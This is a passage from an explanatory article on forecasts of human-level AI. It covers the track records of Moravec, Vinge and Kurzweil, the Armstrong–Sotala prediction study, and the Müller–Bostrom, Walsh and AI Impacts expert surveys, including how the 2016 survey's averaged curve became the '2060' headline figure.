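| Around 1980 | 1 trillion | Supercomputer | 20 years |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 personal computer | 40 years |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | 40 years |

Moravec's forecast date moved from 2028 to 2038 between 1988 and 1998, although the machine in the later forecast was also ten times cheaper. In 1998, he also correctly forecast small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, but the multipurpose household robots he expected by 2010 did not arrive on time. He guessed that his timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

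The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He thought it could come from AI, computer networks, links between brains and machines, or improved human biology.

Vinge acknowledged weaknesses in his forecast, whose range has four years left. He expected many false starts in writing the software, and so thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority thought computers might be ten billion times too weak. In that case, he wrote, the event he predicted might never happen.

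### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029, so he has a longer record to check than most forecasters. The grades differ widely:

| Graders | Target year | Statements | Judged right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | About half |
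| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the earlier count. In the later count, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of his predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought fair because the book had made predictions by decade.

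The volunteers answered public calls from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the "Moore's law hence AI" criticism. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how they rated statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong wrote that about as many were right as wrong, which he found pretty good for ten-year predictions. The predictions about 2019 did much worse. The technology news site Slashdot reported that the assessors rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest.

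Much of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 is about wording. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people carried music players in their pockets and clipped them to their blouses. Few readers in 1999 would have taken the sentence that way. He had a stronger case for displays that project images onto the eye, because he had predicted only that they would exist, and they did.

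A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides up the text. A paragraph with four claims, one of them false, scores 75% if each claim counts separately and zero if every part must be right. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* added that misreading a prediction tends to lower the score, because most claims the forecaster never intended will turn out false.

The volunteers' grades are probably the better guide, because the volunteers had no stake in the result. Some of the failed predictions were early rather than wrong. When Fortune (2017) asked Kurzweil for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. Most of the listed predictions concern devices and social changes, so neither his 86% nor the volunteers' 24% is the chance that he is right about human-level AI.

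His date for that is 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". He has also predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by that year. A program has already passed it in five-minute conversations, but the broader prediction is still open as of December 2026.

### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala studied AI predictions as a group. For the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to one year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the author gave probabilities, the year by which the author put the chance at 50%.

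The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95, or 36%, fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala mentioned a common explanation, that a forecast of about twenty years makes the predictor's work seem relevant but cannot be proved wrong during their current career. They treated the pattern as weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named it in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people could copy their minds into computers and found that the dates matched each predictor's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data.

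Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 of the AI predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, had AI arriving within five years of the predictor's expected death. This counts against the strict form of the law, though people could still favor dates at some earlier point in their lives.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reached the same conclusion by another method. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older people should expect a much shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. The law might still hold for predictions about mind copying, which, unlike human-level AI by itself, could save the predictor from death.

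Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, and the experts included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who attributed a quotation to Marvin Minsky that Minsky denied. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

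Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the person's field:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although they are small. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

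AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years from the data, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median prediction for when AI would become more likely than not was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method. Part of the gap arises because Armstrong could read "within about 100 years" as fifty years, the midpoint of the range, where AI Impacts would use the full hundred.

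Armstrong and Sotala had also found that current predictions resembled 15 that had already failed. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the failed group leaves out longer forecasts that may turn out just as wrong. A prediction made in 1995, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 17 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old predictions with new ones.

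AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times. The similarity is unsurprising because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, though if forecasters keep predicting a wait of thirty years, most of them must be wrong. The six predictions made before 1980 were more optimistic. All gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

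### Surveys of experts

Surveys can also reach doubters who would never have published a prediction. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, survey respondents gave dates roughly ten years later, though the groups were only loosely matched.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published one such survey in 2011, of participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. According to Müller and Bostrom, 21 people filled in a paper form that was not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of passing the school exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Machines passed the exams and, if a five-minute version counts, the Turing test well before those dates.

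Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They used a less demanding definition of HLMI than the later Oxford surveys, a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It did not have to do every task, outperform human workers or cost less. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

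Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses, a rate of 31%:

| Group | Responses | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
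| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom summarized the median years as a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They left out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question. Including those answers would have made the 90% date later.

The respondents also chose the research approaches they thought would contribute most, picking as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, got 40%, and faster hardware got 37%.

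The combined median was as early as 2040 largely because 42% of the responses came from the AGI conferences. The median in each of the other groups was between 2048 and 2050, so the combined figure would also have been in that range without the AGI participants. People who attend a conference on AGI have usually decided that it is worth working on now, and someone who expects it in 200 years has less reason to go, so this group's answers were probably skewed toward earlier dates.

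In the MIRI collection, too, AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, with medians of 2033 and 2051 for predictions made since 2000. Elsewhere, AI Impacts put the difference at anywhere from about five to at least sixty years. AGI researchers might know more about the problem, or optimism might have drawn them to it, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for "more than fifty years" and another 41% were for "never". Müller and Bostrom's survey got very different answers, partly because it had a different audience and partly because it asked an easier question.

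The results could also have been affected by who chose to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a main speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, refused to fill in what he called a "biased questionnaire" and a waste of time. If other skeptics did the same, the medians are too early. Müller and Bostrom tested this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, from the philosophy conference and the list of most-cited authors. Three answered. The two from the most-cited list gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the conference participant gave a later one.

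## The 2016 Oxford survey and where the 2060 figure comes from

The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 as part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, with Nick Bostrom as its director, and closed in April 2024. Bostrom's survey with Müller had relied heavily on people from AGI conferences. The institute later supported a larger survey of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace, Dafoe and Evans listed the institute as an affiliation on the first version of the paper, and Dafoe and Zhang listed Yale, so news reports usually credited both Oxford and Yale.

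### Whom the survey asked, and how

Grace and colleagues invited the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), two leading machine-learning conferences, to take the survey. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 (21%) responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016. The invitation email offered payment for about 12 minutes' work but did not mention the survey's topic, because people with strong views on a subject are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

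Each person received a random subset of the questions to keep the survey short. Most forecast HLMI directly, while a smaller group forecast FAOL, so the HLMI result comes from fewer than 352 people. Grace and colleagues broke down the HLMI forecasts by citation count, and the four groups add up to 224 people.

Half of the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions and estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI existing to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed-years questions and estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the wording of both. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the 40 was a typing error for 50. The appendix to the paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50.

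Both versions included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast leaves out the risk that a war or economic collapse stops research. Someone who put that risk at 10% over the period would have to lower a 50% forecast to about 45%.

The survey also included an indirect way to estimate the date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a tenth of the distance in six years, the rest would take another 54 years at the same pace. Grace and colleagues kept these answers separate from the HLMI forecast.

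### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve. To fill in the rest, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The shape k determines the form of the curve, the scale θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. For each respondent, a computer used the method of least squares to find the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers to fit three points, it usually misses the answers slightly.

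Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all respondents' curves for each future year. They included both wordings in the average because they knew of no clear evidence about which produces better forecasts.

An invented example with two respondents shows what this does. The first expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 66 years. The second answers 25, 100 and 264 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 28.9 fits the first set of answers, and one with k = 1.5 and θ = 84.5 fits the second. When k is 1, the formula shortens to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), so the first respondent's probability for 45 years is 1 − e^(−45/28.9), or 79%. The other values are:

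| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 45 | 79% | 21% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The average probability reaches 50% at 45 years, even though one respondent thinks HLMI will very probably have arrived by then and the other thinks it very probably will not have.

Other ways of combining the same two people's forecasts give different results. The midpoint between their medians is 60 years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, took the median k and the median θ across respondents and drew a single curve from them, which here gives about 53 years. They preferred this method because there is evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts and because it is less sensitive to extreme answers.

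The early part of an averaged curve depends mostly on the optimists. In the example, the average reaches 10% after 6 years almost entirely because of the first respondent. Similarly, the survey's averaged curve reached 10% after nine years, but the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question put the 10% point at 15 years, and the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave HLMI a 1% chance within ten years. The forecast of a 10% chance by 2025 was therefore much more optimistic than a typical respondent's.

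The gamma distribution also assumes that AI will eventually outperform humans at every task, because every gamma curve approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues, who also used gamma curves, warn that respondents may not believe this and that the distant part of the forecast should be interpreted with care. The assumption matters less for the first few decades, where respondents' answers constrain the curve.

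Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence band around the average. They made 10,000 random selections from their respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the curve each time. The band indicates how much the average might have changed if other, similar researchers had replied. It does not measure how wrong the researchers might be about AI.

### What the researchers forecast

The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years. For FAOL, the chance reached 10% at 20 years and 50% at 122 years. Since the two events are so closely related, much of the gap between the forecasts probably comes from how the survey asked the questions.

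The respondents disagreed widely about when HLMI would exist, and many did not realize it. According to AI Impacts, more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher on this.

The largest difference Grace and colleagues found was between regions. The averaged curve reached 50% after 30 years for the 68 people who had taken their first degree in Asia, and after 74 years for the 64 who had taken theirs in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from, and many of the Asian respondents were working or studying outside Asia by 2016.

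Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Leslie Willcocks of the London School of Economics, quoted in Business Standard, suggested that it might reflect cultural differences in opinions about technology. The 45-year figure depends on the mix of people who replied. The same method would probably have produced an earlier date if more of the conference authors had been Asian, and a later date if more had been North American.

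Researchers' seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference to the dates they gave. Grace and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The regional gap was far too large to be chance, but the effects of citation count and years in the field were small, and chance alone would produce effects of that size almost half the time.

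The people who forecast FAOL first gave dates for four occupations, one of which was their own. They expected machines to take over the work of an AI researcher long after other respondents expected machines to do everything:

| Years until a 50% chance | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task | 30 | 74 |
| The job of AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL: every occupation | 104 | 169 |

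European respondents put the automation of AI research 80 years away, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do AI research, so the AI researcher's job cannot outlast HLMI by fifty years or more. The Asian group's combined forecasts even had all occupations becoming automatable five years before AI researcher, which is one of those occupations.

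One possible reason is that people see more of the difficulties in work they know well. But the same respondents went through the occupations one by one, which alone may have made them more cautious. AI Impacts also warns against comparing the job of AI researcher with the single task of proving publishable mathematical theorems, which respondents expected AI to do in about 43 years. The paper's timeline places the two side by side as "AI researcher" and "math research", so a reader could conclude that AI research is the harder subject. A whole job includes many tasks, so it should take longer to automate than a single task in any field.

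### How 45 years became 2060

The survey team gives the year as 2061, for instance in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). No calculation from the 2016 answers gave 2060.

The round figure of 2060 came from headlines, probably starting with *New Scientist*'s "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts". *Newsweek* used the same year. An agency story in Business Standard, dated June 1, 2017, repeats a comment that Eleni Vasilaki of the University of Sheffield had made to *New Scientist*, but its text gives only the 45 years. Nature World News' *AI to beat humans in 2060* (2017) treated the two figures as equivalent, giving a 50% chance "in 45 years or in 2060".

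Several neighboring years are also in circulation, and all of them go back to the same set of answers:

| Year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2057 | The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, 40 years |
| 2058 | All the 2016 answers, combined by Zhang and colleagues' method |
| 2060 | 2061, rounded by headline writers |
| 2061 | The averaged curve, counted from 2016 |
| 2062 | The averaged curve, counted from 2017, when the paper appeared |

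Grace and colleagues use the 2057 figure in the same paper as the 45-year estimate. It is the plain median of the answers from the half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, with no fitted curves or averaging. Earlier surveys had asked the question in this form, so it is the fairest number to compare with their results. AI Impacts, which published the figure in June 2017, seems to have counted forty years from 2017, since forty years from 2016 is 2056.

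The year 2062 also comes from a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues. They went back to the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts, which had collectively put the 50% point at 2062.

These differences are tiny compared with the 44-year gap between the Asian and North American groups. Rounding 2061 to 2060 barely changes the forecast, but leaving out the 50% probability changes its meaning substantially.

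### What the news reports left out

The tracking company Altmetric counted 137 news stories about the paper and ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, according to *Media*, a list of coverage on Grace's website.

Some of the coverage was accurate. CTV News in Canada put "50/50 chance" in its headline, and Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* gave the probability in its first sentence. Others left it out. The Independent opened its story by saying that experts believed AI would be better than humans at all tasks within 45 years, and mentioned the 50% only later, in a quotation from the paper. It also reported that 10% of the experts expected HLMI within nine years, but the survey had found that the respondents' probabilities for that date averaged 10%. That could happen if every respondent gave it a 10% chance and nobody actually expected it.

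The forecast for occupations was also reported without its probability. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) correctly gave the all-tasks forecast as a 50% chance, but stated in the same sentence that the experts believed all jobs would be automated within 120 years, which they had also given a 50% chance.

Many readers also thought Oxford had made the prediction. The World Economic Forum's full headline ended with "according to Oxford University". LBC (2017), the website of a British radio station, ran a humorous piece that attributed the forecasts to the researchers at the institute, Yale and AI Impacts. Nature World News described the study as a publication of the Cornell University Library, which at the time hosted the server that held the preprint.

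The probabilities came from the respondents, not the institute. The respondents were from 43 countries, and 82% worked in academia. The survey team influenced the result by writing the definition of HLMI and choosing the method of averaging. If it had reported the fixed-probabilities median instead, the headlines would have put the date at about 2056.

Elon Musk also misread the figure. Replying to *New Scientist* on Twitter, he put the date nearer to 2030 to 2040 and wrote that "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". The 2060 figure came from the dates respondents gave, not from extrapolating a trend. The survey did ask about past progress, which would have allowed a linear projection, but the 45-year figure does not use those answers. In them, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 10% said it had been faster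 in the first half, so most gave their dates believing that progress had sped up.

### Who did not reply

Almost four-fifths of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not answer. If their views differed from those of the researchers who did, the result could be far off. For example, if they would have given HLMI an average 30% chance of arriving within 45 years, instead of 50%, the figure for the whole group would be 0.21 × 50% + 0.79 × 30%, or about 34%.

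Nobody can ask people who don't reply what they think, but their careers are public. Grace and colleagues collected data on 399 randomly chosen authors who had not responded and compared them with respondents:

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% |
| First degree in Europe | 27% | 24% |
| First degree in North America | 25% | 22% |
| Women | 5% | 10% |
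| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |

They described the differences as small and concluded that the characteristics they had measured could not have caused a large bias. The table supports this for region, which matters most to the forecast, but the differences in citations and experience were larger than "small" suggests. On average, the people who did not reply had 65% more citations and two and a half more years in the field. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, so the survey underrepresents established researchers.

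The conclusion probably holds anyway, because among those who replied, neither citations nor seniority was associated with earlier or later dates. The comparison can't show whether people who found the subject interesting enough to answer held different opinions from people with similar careers who didn't. Hiding the topic in the invitation should have reduced this problem, although people could still close the questionnaire if they disliked its first page, which was about HLMI.

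### Toby Walsh's survey

Authors at NIPS and ICML work on machine learning, and researchers in other areas of AI might disagree with them. Grace and colleagues checked this against a survey from early 2017 by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Sydney.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, wanted to know which occupations people thought were at risk of automation. He collected answers from 200 authors at two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he invited readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public, and got 548 responses. At the end, he asked all three groups when HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were:

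| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Grace and colleagues compared the experts' 2061 and 2065 with their own 2057, called the results very close, and took this as a sign that their findings would hold for experts outside machine learning. Walsh's 2061 matches the year from the averaged curve by coincidence. His respondents chose from a list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh calculated 2061 by interpolating between the two.

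The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the two surveys asked about different events. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which covers only most professions, although Grace and colleagues described his question as almost identical to theirs. Grace and colleagues note in their appendix that an easier definition should lead to earlier dates, but his respondents gave slightly later ones. Either Walsh's experts were more cautious than the machine-learning researchers, or respondents in both surveys paid little attention to the exact definition and answered a vaguer question about human-level AI.

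Walsh's survey is more informative about Müller and Bostrom's. He used the same definition, but his AI experts gave a median year of 2061, while theirs gave 2040. This fits Walsh's earlier suspicion that the large number of AGI respondents made Müller and Bostrom's survey too optimistic. Their 2040 is almost the same as the 2039 that the general readers gave.

He also describes a March 2016 poll in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence is harder to reach than human-level performance, so the poll does not contradict the Oxford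 survey, but it does show that a sizable minority of prominent researchers would pick "never" if a survey offered it, at least for superintelligence.

### Researchers as forecasters

Even with a perfect sample, a survey of AI researchers measures only their opinions, and they have no training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing a long-running study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which found that experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did. AI seems even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs.

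They reply that long-run progress tends to be regular and that an average of guesses is better than one guess chosen at random. Their examples from AI are game playing, computer vision and solving certain logic problems, where performance had improved fairly regularly and researchers who knew the trends could use them.

This shows that the respondents could have made good forecasts, but not that they did. The survey did not require anyone to consult a trend, and a researcher working from one would probably not have predicted that AI would take decades longer to do AI research than to do every task. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one researcher's pessimism about robots and another's enthusiasm, but not mistakes that most of the field shares. Beating a randomly chosen researcher is also a low standard if, as in Tetlock's study, a simple extrapolation would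 do better than the experts.

*MIT Technology Review* suspected that a forecast of forty years might only mean "after I retire", since that is about the length of a working life. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* reports that the team found no evidence for this. If researchers had been thinking of their retirement, those who had been in the field longer should have forecast shorter waits, but the survey data show no such pattern.

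A simpler reason for caution is that many respondents had not thought much about the subject. When asked how much they had considered when HLMI or something similar would be developed, 33% answered "a little" or "very little", while 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal".

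## Repeat surveys from 2019 to 2024, and how wording moves the date

Researchers have repeated the 2016 survey four times. The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for FAOL has always been much later, so the date in a headline about these surveys depends on which event the writer picks.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI: 10% year | HLMI: 50% year | FAOL: 50% year |
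|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019, new respondents, easier definition | 296 | – | 2060 | – |
| 2019, people from the 2016 survey | 49 | – | 2076 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

### The repeats

Zhang and colleagues ran the first repeat in the fall of 2019. They invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 524 replied. Many skipped the forecasting questions, and a few gave unreadable answers or probabilities that fell over time, which left 296 usable responses.

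Zhang and colleagues also changed the event to machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one. This is easier than the original HLMI, because machines could fail at almost a tenth of the tasks, had to beat only a typical worker, and could cost more than people. The forecast date should therefore have been earlier, but it was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers combined in the same way. A difference that small could easily be chance.

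The 49 people from the 2016 survey got the original definition, and their 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. Their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57 in little more than three years. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so the shift is only weak evidence that these researchers had become more pessimistic.

AI Impacts asked the original questions again in 2022. Grace first reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, or by 2059, and small corrections to the data and code later changed the date to 2060. She described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The predicted wait had shortened by that much, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the date was only a year or two earlier. The FAOL date was 26 years later than in the 2016 survey.

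In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated the survey, inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Of those it contacted, 15% took part. It asked 1,714 participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). The averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

The latest survey round that AI Impacts lists is from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". However, at least one estimate did not move sooner. According to Todd, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, compared with a combined forecast of 27 years, or 2050, for a similar task in the 2023 survey.

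### Why the date moved between 2022 and 2023

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and the more capable GPT-4 (March 2023), Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots, and thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI. These events are the obvious explanation for the 13-year move, but parts of the survey had also changed.

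AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, so they don't explain the difference in results. Grace and colleagues found that the wider set of conferences, a more plausible explanation, had no notable effect on opinion.

A different mix of countries could also have brought the date closer, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave earlier dates in 2016, 2019 and 2023. In 2023, their HLMI date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. If the gap was similar in 2022, even going from a sample with none of these researchers to one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years, and the real change in the mix must have been far smaller.

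The result also holds under the question wording that produces later dates. Half of the 2023 respondents answered that version, which asked for probabilities for fixed years. Their 50% point was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both halves of the 2022 sample combined.

The remaining explanation is what happened in those fourteen months, but the surveys can't separate the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 because both came out between the two rounds. GPT-3, an earlier language model that already wrote fluent paragraphs, came out in 2020, yet the date was 2060 in both 2019 and 2022. So using a chatbot every day, or hearing others talk about one, may have changed more minds than the technical results did. Testing this would have required surveying the same people before and after each release.

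The change in opinion was also smaller than a 13-year shift suggests. Among the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the average chance of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, a rise of about one percentage point a year. At that rate, adding 13 points to the average probability for each year brings the 50% date 13 years closer. Forecasts for the 32 milestones in both surveys came only one year closer on average, although most of these milestones were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move.

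The FAOL curve is even flatter. When Adamczewski recalculated it from the 2023 answers, it reached 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. On such a flat curve, a shift of a few percentage points can move the 50% year by decades, which may be why that year went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. Still, the 48-year drop after 2022 was probably not just due to who happened to reply. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities and found that chance would rarely produce one that large (p = 0.0052).

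### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, the forecast date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two events, so no single respondent had to believe in this gap. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar opinions, so something about the questions must have caused the gap.

The gap also runs in the wrong direction. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, any future in which HLMI has arrived by a given year is also one in which FAOL has arrived, so for every year t,

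P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

If each person's answers follow this rule, the average must too. FAOL is even slightly easier to satisfy, because it only requires that someone *could* build the machines. Yet respondents on average gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL only 12.3%.

Treating an occupation as more than its tasks doesn't seem to explain the 69-year gap. A nurse, for example, also has to decide what to do next and notice when a plan is going wrong, but these look like tasks too. Combining them may be a separate problem that takes engineers some years to solve after HLMI, but 69 years seems too long when machines would already do engineering better than people.

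Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations. One is that only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The averages show how much disruption that would take. If the two groups agreed about everything else, and a disruption would always delay FAOL past the 20-year mark, the chance of one within 20 years would have to be

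1 − 12.3/34.7 = 65%.

Some researchers may be that gloomy, but it is an implausible average for the whole field.

Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks". This does not fit well with the answers FAOL respondents gave when asked to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56, ahead of management with 49. These answers are not evidence against the suspicion that some respondents were forecasting adoption.

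Considering occupations one by one may matter more, and may already have made respondents more cautious in 2016. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. Respondents forecasting HLMI were asked about "every task" without first having to picture the hardest one. A survey could test this effect by asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer.

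The HLMI date also fits badly with another set of answers from 2023. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Anyone who believes that should not expect the full automation of occupations to take 69 years after HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that the published dates leave two human generations in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people while the world stays much the same. He attributed this to respondents "choosing not to think about this too hard".

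### Years and probabilities

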